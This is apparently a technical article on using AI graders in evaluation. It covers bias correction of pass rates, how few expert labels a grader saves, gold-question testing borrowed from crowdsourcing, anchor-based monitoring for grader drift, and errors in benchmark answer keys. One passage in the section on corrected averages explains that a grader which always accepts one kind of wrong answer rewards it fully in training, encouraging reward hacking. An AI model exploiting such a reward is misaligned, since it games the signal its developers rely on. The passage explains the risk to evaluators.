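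Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 labels that experts produced in two hours. A live trial with customers later confirmed the ranking. The grader's raw scores had not distinguished the versions, because it inflated the scores of all three.

### When the labelled outputs have a different pass rate

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction, despite its wide intervals, because it remains valid when the trusted set contains a different share of correct outputs from the collection being scored, whereas the alternatives become biased. Such differences are common. Developers may have added difficult cases to study the grader's mistakes, or the labels may be older than the outputs.

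Suppose 60% of the labelled outputs are correct, while the true pass rate of the new collection is 40%, and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. It accepts 66% of the labelled outputs and 54% of the new ones, so it overestimates the pass rate by six points on the labelled set and 14 on the new collection. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts six points from 54% and reports 48%. PPI++ does worse, at about 53%, because it gives more weight to the labelled sample's own pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 40% because it uses only the grader's error rates from the labelled set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the labelled set's pass rate from 25% to 75% and kept the true rate at 50%.

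The choice of method depends on where the labels came from. If the labelled outputs are a fresh random sample of the collection, PPI++ is better, because the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels less efficiently. If the trusted set is older or deliberately unbalanced, PPI++ can give a narrow interval around the wrong number. The Rogan–Gladen correction still needs q1 and q0 to be the same for the trusted set and the new outputs, which is doubtful when a different model wrote the new outputs.

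Error rates can also depend on features such as answer length. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often when they are long, and the new collection has more long answers, the grader's overall specificity will fall even though its behaviour at each length has not changed. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging the results. This requires enough labels in each group.

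### Labelling where the grader is unsure

Expert labels add little information on outputs where the grader is almost always right. Stratified labelling divides the collection into groups, for instance by the grader's confidence, and gives more labels to the groups where its errors vary most. If the grader disagrees with experts on 8% of the outputs in the high-confidence half and 36% in the low-confidence half, the low-confidence half should get nearly two-thirds of the labels. The analyst corrects the grader's estimate for each group separately and weights the results by group size, so the extra labels do not bias the overall estimate.

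Active labelling applies the same idea to single outputs. In the version Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, each output gets its own probability of going to an expert, which is higher where the grader seems more likely to be wrong. The analyst weights each labelled output by the inverse of that probability, so an output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times and one with a 2% chance counts fifty times. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but if the grader makes a confident mistake and that output happens to reach an expert, it can shift the whole result. The method therefore works best when the grader's confidence reliably indicates its errors.

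*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence groups with limits on the grader's error rates. The method estimates the pass rate and the error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the labels, so that a few unrepresentative labels cannot push it to an implausible value. The limits add a small bias but make the estimate steadier. Without confidence groups, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. With them, it reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would have achieved. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

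### Very small samples

The guarantee that PPI++ is at least as good as labels alone applies to large samples. The analyst has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and a bad estimate can make the result worse. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, showed this on more than 50,000 answers from various language models, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 other answers, and compared the estimated refusal rate with the true one. Compared with labels alone, PPI++ reduced the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others.

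They trace the failures to graders that nearly always give the same verdict. Suppose a grader marks only one of 20 labelled answers as a refusal. The estimated λ will be close to 1 if the expert agrees about that answer, and close to zero or slightly negative if the expert disagrees. The analyst will therefore trust the grader almost completely or hardly at all, depending on a single label.

Their remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive number to the denominator of the formula for the weight λ and so pulls λ towards zero. Where PPI++ had done 20% worse than labels alone, the ridge version did about 10% better. Its advantage over labels alone was largest at around 20 labels, and with larger samples it gave nearly the same results as PPI++.

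Arawjo's software package, evalstats, takes a similar approach. It pulls λ towards a more stable value and accounts for the uncertainty in λ in its error bars. It also does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose this floor partly because false positives were hardest to control at that size in simulations, and partly because of Eyre and Madras's results. He describes it as a cutoff below which the package makes no guarantees, so 15 labels may still be far too few for a given question.

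These fixes address the objection that correction makes the estimate worse, but an estimate corrected with only a handful of labels is still imprecise. With 15 labels and a true pass rate of 40%, the standard error from labels alone is about 13 points. An excellent grader, with a ρ² of 0.5, would reduce it to about nine.

Adding more graders does not solve the shortage of labels either. Seven pass-or-fail graders can produce 128 different patterns of verdicts, and an analyst who wants to know how often answers with each pattern are correct needs labels for all the common patterns. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared tables with a separate estimate for each pattern to simpler rules, such as a weighted average of the verdicts. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, although the difference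 was statistically clear in only 11.

### A corrected average and a single verdict

Correcting the 40% model's score does not change any of the grader's verdicts. A third of the outputs the grader accepted are still wrong, and the correction does not identify them. This does no harm when the purpose is to publish a pass rate, but it matters a great deal when somebody uses individual verdicts to decide which answer a patient sees or which answer earns a reward in training.

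Subtracting the average error of 0.14 from every reward would not change training, because the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, which would fall by the same amount.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to single verdicts helps a little more. An accepted answer gets (1 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 1.17, and a rejected one gets (0 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or −0.5. Over many verdicts, correct answers then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader. But each wrongly accepted answer still gets 1.17, the same as a correct answer that is accepted.

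The averages are also correct only if the grader's mistakes are spread randomly over the incorrect answers. If the grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns the full reward every time, which encourages reward hacking. Divekar lists corrected signals for automated critics, which score and help refine a system's outputs, as future work.

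## The view that a grader saves few labels

In the last section's example, 5,000 grader verdicts added only as much precision as about 100 more expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the grader scores. Developers face this problem whenever they test a new model that may be better than any available grader.

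### How many labels the verdicts are worth

The grader's verdicts predict a share ρ² of the variation in the expert labels, and unlimited grading removes that share. The rest is variation among outputs that received the same verdict, which only more labels can reduce. The variance of PPI++, from the last section, then becomes

θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / m.

Without a grader, M labels give a variance of θ(1 − θ)/M. Setting the two equal shows how many labels the analyst would need without the grader:

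M / m = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

This ratio is the gain. It also follows that m = M(1 − ρ²), so the share of labels saved is simply ρ². For pass-or-fail verdicts,

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)·J² / [p(1 − p)].

For the 40% model, this is 0.24 × 0.36 / (0.54 × 0.46), or about 0.35, so the gain is at most about 1.5 and the grader saves at most about a third of the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the labels and verdicts.

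Large savings require very accurate graders. To save nine labels in ten on a model that passes half its tasks, a grader needs sensitivity and specificity of about 97.5%. If the model passes 90% of its tasks, both must be about 99%.

### Why the gain stops at two

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample from the collection that the grader scores.
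- The method treats the grader as a black box and makes no use of what the tasks or outputs contain.
- The estimate is unbiased whatever the model's pass rate and the grader's error rates turn out to be, so the analyst cannot borrow error rates from an earlier model.
- The grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model passes its tasks (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ θ).

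The last assumption is the theorem's version of "no more accurate than the model". The comparison is exact for questions with two possible answers if the grader answers each question itself and accepts outputs that match its answer, because its agreement with the experts then equals its own accuracy. For other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if grading an output is about as hard as producing one.

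An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tasks. A grader that is no more accurate than the model makes at least ten mistakes. These do the least damage if there are exactly ten and all of them are rejections of correct outputs. The grader then accepts 80 outputs, all correct, and rejects 20, of which half are correct. Only the rejected outputs are still uncertain, so the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 before grading, a gain of a factor of 1.8.

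For any pass rate θ, this best case leaves a share 2(1 − θ) of the outputs equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Each has a variance of 1/4, so the remaining variance is (1 − θ)/2. Dividing θ(1 − θ) by this gives a gain of 2θ, which approaches two only as θ approaches one. By the proof, no other pattern of mistakes does better, and many do far worse. If the grader in the example had instead accepted all ten incorrect outputs, it would have accepted every output and saved no labels.

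The theorem does not cover the 40% model, because the grader agrees with the experts on 78% of that model's outputs, far more than 40%. The gain formula still applies. The table shows how many labels the same grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, would save on better models.

| True pass rate | Agreement with experts | Labels saved, at most | Gain, at most | Does the cap of two apply? |
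|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 1.5 | No |
| 75% | 85% | 36% | 1.6 | No |
| 90% | 88% | 24% | 1.3 | Yes |
| 95% | 89% | 15% | 1.2 | Yes |

Agreement rises down the table, while the saving eventually falls by more than half. Dorner and colleagues prove that even very high agreement does not guarantee any saving. Suppose a grader ignores the outputs and accepts 90% of them at random. On a model that passes 90% of its tasks, the grader agrees with the experts 82% of the time, and its average score exactly matches the pass rate. But the analyst can't know this without labels, and checking the average takes as many labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

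The saving is even smaller when the model and the grader make the same mistakes. Suppose the model answers two-option questions and is right wherever the grader is right, and on some other questions too. Whenever the model is wrong, the grader is also wrong, and with only two options they must give the same wrong answer. The grader therefore accepts all of the model's wrong answers and rejects only correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain in this case is at most 1.125, which saves at most one label in nine.

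### The savings in experiments

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B graded other models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each grader answered the questions itself and accepted another model's answer if it matched its own. The gain stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, which was weaker than GPT-4 but much closer to it than Llama 2 7B was.

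The gain stayed below two on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the grader, though it came close for some models. It also stayed below two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

They also tried two ways of getting more out of the grader. The first was to use its confidence instead of a bare pass or fail. This helped consistently when Llama 3.1 405B was the grader, but the gain stayed below two when the model being graded was stronger (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or only slightly weaker. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the grader. The second was to analyse MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a grader that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the gain was below two in every subject. When those models graded GPT-4,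 the gain exceeded two in six subjects with one model as the grader and in a single subject with the other.

These are upper limits that assume unlimited grading, so the savings in practice would be smaller. The earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found a gain above 1.5 and never found a gain of 2. But the MMLU experiment favours the sceptics, because the graders had no answer key and had to solve every question themselves.

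### A test on workplace tasks

The sceptics' best recent evidence comes from tasks that have no answer key. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks with the scores from 33 grader configurations, which included 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The human raters reported experience in the relevant occupation and rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant it was usable without edits.

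The workers found 61% of the responses usable, while the graders' figures ranged from 3% to 98%. Correcting a grader's average was easy, but its scores were poor predictors of individual ratings. Even after recalibration, the best configuration explained only 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings. By the gain formula, each label collected and combined with the grader's scores is worth at most 1.09 labels used alone, which reduces the standard error by about 4%.

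Lyu and Thompson then simulated studies in which workers had labelled 5% to 50% of the tasks. With a tuned weight on the raw scores, the standard error ranged from 4% lower than with labels alone to 2% higher. With full weight on the scores, it was up to 1.8 times as large. When the analyst also used the labels to recalibrate the grader, the confidence intervals were wider than those from labels alone at every labelling level. With a quarter of the tasks labelled, the extra width was equivalent to losing 3% to 12% of the labels.

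The labels may be part of the problem. Each response had only one rating, so nobody can tell how much of the unexplained variance comes from the graders and how much from differences between workers. Noisy labels limit the saving even for a perfect grader. Suppose two experts each pass half of the outputs, agree on three-quarters of them, and make their mistakes independently. Their labels have a correlation of 0.5, and a grader that is always right would have a ρ² of 0.5 with either expert's labels, so it would save at most half of them. The workplace result therefore shows that the graders could replace very few of these ratings, but it doesn't prove that they were poor judges of quality.

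Developers often want to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one, and a grader can save even fewer labels in this comparison. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves little difference for the grader to detect. The grader helps more if it also makes the same mistakes on both versions, because these cancel out in the comparison.

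### When a grader can save more

The theorem compares the grader's error rate with the model's failure rate. The grader's rate can be much lower if the grader has a reference answer, runs code, looks up sources, or uses far more computation to check an answer than the model used to produce it. Some outputs are also easier to check than to produce. For example, deciding whether an answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance is easier than giving good medical advice. Dorner and colleagues accept that the limit does not hold for such tasks, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader.

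The theorem also extends to graders that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures, the cap rises from two to four. If it makes a tenth as many, the cap rises to 20. These are upper limits, and the actual gain can be much smaller. With the 40% model, the grader made 22 mistakes per 100 outputs and the model had 60 failures, yet the gain was only 1.5.

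Extra computation can make a grader much more accurate. When GPT-4 solved the MT-Bench mathematics problems before grading them, it wrongly accepted 3 answers in 20, down from 14 in 20. If GPT-4 also accepts 90% of correct answers, and the model being graded passes half its tasks, this improvement raises the possible saving from about 6% of the labels to about 56%. Twenty trials are too few for a precise figure, but the improvement is large enough to matter.

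The gain from reference answers is partly offset by the work of writing them, which an expert usually has to do. But unlike an expert label, which applies to one output from one model, a reference answer can help grade every later model on the same task.

A developer could also give up the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. If a grader made mistakes at the same rates on every model's outputs, labels for one model would help correct the scores of all the others, and the saving would grow with each new model. Dorner and colleagues rule this out because a grader's bias can vary widely between models. Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and those who favour correction depends on whether the bias varies that widely in practice, which is an empirical question.

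Even a modest saving in labels can be worthwhile. If an expert takes four hours to label one output, reaching the precision of 300 labels with only 200 saves 400 hours, or $200,000 at the $500 an hour that Unell and colleagues assumed for medical labels. But a grader needs many unlabelled outputs to achieve this, and benchmarks with such demanding tasks are often small. If there are only 300 tasks and experts have labelled 200, only 100 unlabelled outputs remain. The effective sample size for the 40% model then rises from 200 to about 226, instead of 300.

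### Measuring the saving in advance

An analyst can estimate the saving by having experts label a random sample of the current model's outputs and calculating ρ² from their labels and the grader's verdicts. With 200 labels, an estimated ρ² of 0.35 is uncertain by about 0.12 either way. That is too rough to predict the exact saving, but it is enough to rule out the grader replacing most of the experts' work.

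The same sample shows whether the cap of two applies. The analyst counts the outputs that the experts marked as failures and the outputs on which the grader disagreed with the experts. If the model passes at least half its tasks, the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, and the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures, then the grader can save at most half of the labels. With a small sample, the two counts may be too close to show whether the cap applies.

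Youden's J gives a quicker check. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any grader better than chance, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)·J² and J. A grader with a J of 0.6 can therefore save at most 60% of the labels. In their experiments, ρ² was usually much closer to the lower limit. For the 40% model, the lower limit is 0.346 and ρ² is 0.348.

If ρ² is low, a second expert should label some of the same outputs. If the two experts' labels correlate strongly with each other but weakly with the grader's verdicts, a better grader could save more labels. If the experts' labels also correlate weakly with each other, clarifying the labelling instructions or collecting several labels for each output will help much more than improving the grader.

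## The view that a grader should be tested continuously with known-answer questions

Crowdsourcing platforms pay many people to do small tasks online, such as deciding whether a search result matches a query. The companies that post the tasks don't know the workers and can't check most of their answers. Some companies therefore mix gold questions into the ordinary work and keep testing workers for as long as they stay.

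Researchers who want to treat a model grader the same way point to a weakness in the other three views: expert labels collected once show only how the grader performed at the time. If somebody changes the grader's prompt, or its provider replaces the underlying model, the old error rates and any corrections based on them may no longer apply.

### How a platform tests its workers

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) describe a complete system of this kind in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*. Workers sorted products returned by an online shop's search engine into four categories: "matching", "not matching", "off topic" and "spam". For the query "iPhone", a phone was "matching" and a phone case was "not matching". The gold questions came from results that the shop's own experts had already judged.

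Each worker first had to pass an unpaid test of 20 gold questions. After that, every 20 ordinary results came with five gold ones. A worker who got a gold question wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it. The system used each worker's accuracy on gold questions to estimate their accuracy on everything else, warned workers whose gold accuracy fell too low, and blocked those who did not improve. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 took the entry test and 116 passed.

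A score based on a few gold questions is unreliable. Suppose a platform keeps workers who answer at least 70% of their gold questions correctly. After ten questions, it will have dropped about 12% of workers whose true accuracy is 80% and kept about 17% of workers who guess between two answers. After 40 questions, these figures fall to about 4% and 1%.

A platform can also keep its weaker workers and give their answers less weight. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten answers per item from untrained workers on five language tasks, 21,690 answers in all, for $25.82. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of four untrained workers matched the other experts about as well as a single expert did. The number of workers needed ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten did not reach the expert's level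 for fear.

On two of the tasks, Snow and colleagues used expert labels to measure each worker's error rates and weighted the votes accordingly. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates such rates without expert labels. In the notation used for graders, a worker's "yes" adds log[q1/(1 − q0)] to the log-odds of "yes", and a "no" adds log[(1 − q1)/q0], which is negative for any worker better than chance. A worker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 adds 1.1 with a "yes" and subtracts 1.9 with a "no". The "no" counts for more because this worker rarely rejects anything that is correct. As in PPI++, workers who answer at random get no weight, and the votes of workers who are usually wrong count in reverse. Compared with a simple majority vote, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on one task and 3.4% on the other. The researchers did all the scoring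 afterwards, so the workers did not face gold questions as they worked.

The same study shows why a platform needs a way to correct its gold questions. On one item, the expert label wrongly said that "the Egyptian president" referred to the head of a company, and workers voted nine to one against it. A live system would have marked down the nine workers who were right.

### Choosing the gold questions

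The mix of answers among the gold questions affects how people work. Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of five versions of the search task that differed only in their gold questions. The share of gold questions whose correct answer was "not matching" ranged from 8% to 84% across the versions. Among the results that were not gold questions, the share was about 83%.

| "Not matching" share of gold questions | Average accuracy of one worker | Precision of one worker on "not matching" |
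|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the gold questions had nearly the same mix of answers as the real work. But a worker who always answered "not matching" would have been right 83% of the time, which is better than the workers' average with any mix tested. Workers apparently learned from the gold questions which answer was common and gave it more often. The majority vote of five workers was most accurate when about half of the gold questions were "not matching", at 87.7%, compared with 85% for the realistic mix.

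Le and colleagues conclude that gold answers should be evenly spread. Their evidence is weak, because they ran each version only once, with between 17 and 37 workers who had passed the entry test, and the share of "off topic" answers changed along with the other shares. Their finding that workers pick up on a lopsided mix of gold answers is more convincing, since accuracy rose at every step of the table.

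Gold questions also have to cover the mistakes that workers make, and a random sample may contain few of these. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed generating gold questions with a program that takes items known to be correct and inserts errors of a kind that workers often miss. This produces a large supply of gold questions, and each wrong answer shows which rule the worker has not understood.

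Even good gold questions become less effective with reuse. Checco and colleagues found that workers who share information can recognise gold questions because, unlike ordinary items, they appear repeatedly. Such workers can then answer the gold questions carefully and rush through the rest, so their scores no longer measure the quality of their ordinary work. To prevent this, a platform has to keep replacing its gold questions, which takes more expert time.

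### How many gold questions to ask

Every gold question takes time that the worker could have spent on an item with an unknown answer. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) study this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for tasks in which people estimate quantities such as prices. More gold questions give a better estimate of each worker's bias but leave fewer answers about the items of interest.

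A simple case shows how the trade-off works. Suppose every worker answers ℓ questions, k of which are gold. Each worker's estimates are too high or too low by a constant amount, with random noise on top. The platform estimates the constant from the gold questions, subtracts it, and averages the corrected answers of several workers for each item. The variance of the result is then proportional to

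(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k),

which is smallest when k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1. A worker who answers 99 questions should get nine gold ones, and a worker who answers 399 should get 19. The exact number matters little. Using 20 gold questions out of 99, about the proportion in the search task, raises the variance by only 8%.

This square-root rule does not apply to a single model grader, because the rule relies on the errors in many workers' estimated biases partly cancelling out. Grading is also so cheap that the right number of gold questions depends only on the price of expert labels and how precisely the developer wants to know the error rates.

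### How a model grader differs from a crowd

Much of the crowdsourcing system exists to deal with human motives. Gold questions discourage people from rushing or cheating, and feedback teaches them the instructions. A model grader does not get tired or bored, and it does not try to earn more by working faster. Unless somebody puts the gold questions in its prompt or its training data, it also carries no memory of them from one request to the next, so the same questions can serve many times. (Leaks into training data are a separate danger.)

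The bigger difference is that a grader tends to repeat its errors. If a misleading answer fools each worker 30% of the time, independently of the others, it will fool a majority of five workers 16% of the time. If a grader accepts that kind of answer because of how it was trained, running it five times will usually give five acceptances. The weighted voting in Snow and colleagues' study assumes that workers err independently given the true answer. Five runs of one grader do not meet this assumption, and five graders trained on similar data may not meet it either.

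Dropping bad workers has no close equivalent in automated grading. A platform that blocks one worker in a hundred still has 99 others, but a developer whose only grader fails has to stop grading or find another.

When a grader's errors are systematic, a few well-chosen gold questions can reveal a lot. If the grader accepts a medical answer with the wrong dose, it will probably accept others like it. This makes Oleson and colleagues' method well suited to graders. A developer can take answers that experts have approved, change a dose or remove a warning, and check whether the grader detects the change. The expert only has to confirm that each change makes the answer wrong, which is usually quicker than judging a new answer. But inserted errors may be easier to detect than models' own errors, so the detection rate should not be used as an estimate of the grader's specificity on real outputs.

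The mix of answers in the gold questions matters here too, although now the developer learns from them. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the grader agrees with a trusted set containing 83% failures will tend to get a grader that rejects too much.

### Detecting a change in the grader

Workers in a crowd come and go one at a time, so the quality of their combined work tends to change gradually, but a new version of an automated grader can change every verdict at once. If a product's scores then drop, its developers will not know whether the product got worse or the grader got stricter.

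*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests the grader with anchors, a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. After every few ordinary items, the current grader scores an anchor drawn at random. The monitor compares the gap between the grader's score and the human label with the average gap at the start. The anchors and their labels never change, so a worse product cannot affect them. If the average gap moves by more than chance allows, the grader has changed.

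Because the monitor checks again after every anchor, it is hard to tell a real change from chance. An ordinary significance test has a 5% risk of a false alarm on each check, and the risk adds up over hundreds of checks. Li ran such a test on a moving window of recent anchors, which he calls standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

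His alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. To bet that the grader has become stricter, it multiplies the stake after each anchor by

1 + λ(b − g),

where g is the current gap rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, b is the average rescaled gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. A second bet with the sign reversed covers leniency. If the grader has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet that starts at 1 and cannot go below zero has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long it runs. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten bets, and sounding the alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10%.

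Li tested the method on 60 simulated runs of 1,200 items each, in which the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. The newer model was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the monitor detected the switch in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, it detected the switch in every run on a set of chatbot answers and in 83% of runs on a set of summaries. The median detection delay on the chatbot answers was 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors.

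A stricter grader causes more trouble, because its low scores look like a decline in the product. Li simulated this by telling the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt. A separate monitor tracked the product's scores, so the anchors had to reveal the grader's change before that monitor signalled a decline in the product, or soon afterwards. With 200 anchors and an allowance of 300 items, the system correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. In a related test with an artificial shift, 50 anchors and a shorter allowance, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

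The guarantee against false alarms requires the starting gap to be exact. It was exact in the simulations because an unchanged grader always returned its stored scores, but real graders vary from one request to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports that when Jiapeng Li, a different researcher, had three graders judge the same 100 software patches a second time with the same prompt, each repeated between 86 and 91 of its verdicts. Nobody can tell whether the other verdicts changed because of random variation or because the providers had changed the models. If 14 verdicts flip at random, the number of acceptances can easily shift by about seven in either direction. A developer should therefore grade the anchors several times at the start. Otherwise, an error in the starting gap may eventually cause the bet to raise a false alarm.

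The monitor tracks only the average gap, so it can also miss a grader that has become worse both at accepting correct answers and at rejecting incorrect ones. Suppose half of the anchors are correct, and a new version lowers sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 and specificity from 0.7 to 0.6. The grader accepts 60% of the anchors before and after, so the average gap stays the same while Youden's J falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Separate bets for correct and incorrect anchors would reveal this. Li also notes that pooling all topics makes it harder to detect a change confined to one of them, such as questions about code.

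Detecting a change in the grader this way doesn't require correct labels, or any labels at all. The average label is the same before and after the change, so it cancels out, and a developer could compare the grader's new scores with its old ones instead. Experts are still needed to judge whether the new version is better or worse.

### New outputs need new gold questions

An anchor set cannot reveal errors that a grader makes only on new outputs. If an unchanged grader accepts more of a new model's mistakes, its scores on the anchors will not change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* concludes that anchors can show that a grader is stable, but not that it is valid on the outputs being compared. The study also found that the same grader accepted failed patches from different real coding agents at very different rates.

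Crowdsourcing platforms have less of this problem when they draw gold questions from the same stream as the ordinary work. The equivalent for graders is to have experts label a random sample of each new model's outputs, which *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* recommends alongside the anchors. To compare a new version of an agent with the old one, it suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks, with both versions' outputs labelled on each.

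The cost depends on how long each output takes to label. At the five minutes per label and $500 an hour assumed earlier for medical work, 40 labels cost about $1,700, which many developers could pay for every release. If each label takes four hours, they cost $80,000 at the same rate. Forty labels also measure a grader's accuracy only roughly. If half of the outputs are incorrect, a specificity of 0.7 is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the sample would reveal a grader that had stopped working but could easily miss a ten-point decline.

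Re-scoring old anchors is much cheaper, and is worth doing whenever the prompt, the model or the surrounding software changes, as well as at regular intervals if an outside provider runs the grader. The anchors should go through the same prompt and software as ordinary outputs, so that a fault in either shows up. A developer who runs an open model on their own hardware can prevent unannounced version changes altogether. Other developers can at least report the grader's version and the date of access, both of which are on Chehbouni and colleagues' checklist, so that readers can later work out which scores came from which grader.

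## How reliable the expert labels are

Anchors, corrections and agreement tests all treat the expert label as correct, but experts make mistakes, and some outputs have no single right label. Most of the evidence on label reliability comes from audits of answer keys, the reference answers supplied with benchmark questions. An expert writes each key once and the grader compares every model's answer with it, so a single wrong key can lead the grader to mark correct answers from every model as wrong.

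### Why labels go wrong

Some errors look like slips. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, asks which of four things is a "biotic" factor (one involving living things) that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reproduces the answer key, which gives "destruction of the ozone layer", although another option is a sudden fall in the supply of animal food.

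Other errors suggest that the question's writer did not know the subject well enough. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an MMLU question about importing a Chinese-made entertainment system into the United States. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall, but GDP stays the same because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

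Ambiguous instructions cause a different kind of error. If a criterion requires that an answer "recommends urgent care", two physicians who both understand the medicine may disagree about whether "see a doctor soon" meets it.

Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice and leads to a different answer.

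A second look will usually catch a careless mistake, but if the expert lacks the knowledge to label an example correctly, a different expert is needed. Ambiguous instructions need to be rewritten. If a question has two right answers, relabelling won't settle it.

Ambiguous questions and debatable answers may be a bigger problem than outright mistakes in expert labels. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 445 medical questions on which four leading models disagreed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every objection, and 60 survived. Of these, 39 concerned ambiguous or flawed questions, 15 concerned questions with an equally defensible alternative answer, four concerned keys that were simply wrong, and two concerned keys that were out of date. The researchers released the disputed questions for clinicians to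 review, so these counts are provisional.

### What label errors do to measured agreement

Suppose a grader is right about 95% of outputs, and the experts mislabel 10% of them at random. The grader and the experts agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%). The grader therefore appears to be 86% accurate.

That calculation assumes the grader and the experts err independently. For pass-or-fail verdicts in general,

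agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c,

where a is the grader's error rate, b is the experts' error rate and c is the share of outputs that both get wrong. If all of the grader's errors fall on outputs that the experts also mislabel, c is 0.05 and agreement rises from 86% to 95%. A grader that repeated every one of the experts' mistakes and made no others would agree with them 100% of the time while being right only 90% of the time. A developer choosing by agreement would prefer it to the more accurate grader with independent errors.

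A grader's agreement with the experts overstates its accuracy whenever it shares more than half of their mistakes (2c > b). This could easily happen if the grader learned from the same textbooks as the experts, or from the experts' earlier labels.

Random label errors distort results most when one kind of output is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the experts mislabel a tenth of each kind. They will mark 180 outputs as incorrect, but only 90 of those are incorrect. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 will reject nearly all of those 90 and accept nearly all of the other 90, so its measured specificity will be 0.5. The experts' errors also carry over into prediction-powered inference, which will give a pass rate of about 82% instead of the true 90%.

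### Audits of three answer keys

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer and the answer key gave another. According to EconoTimes, an earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had already resolved 34 of these, and Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35, leaving six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them.

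Those 63 cases are weak evidence of how many keys are wrong overall, because the researchers checked only keys that the models unanimously disagreed with. The comparison also included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 gives 114 known wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions.

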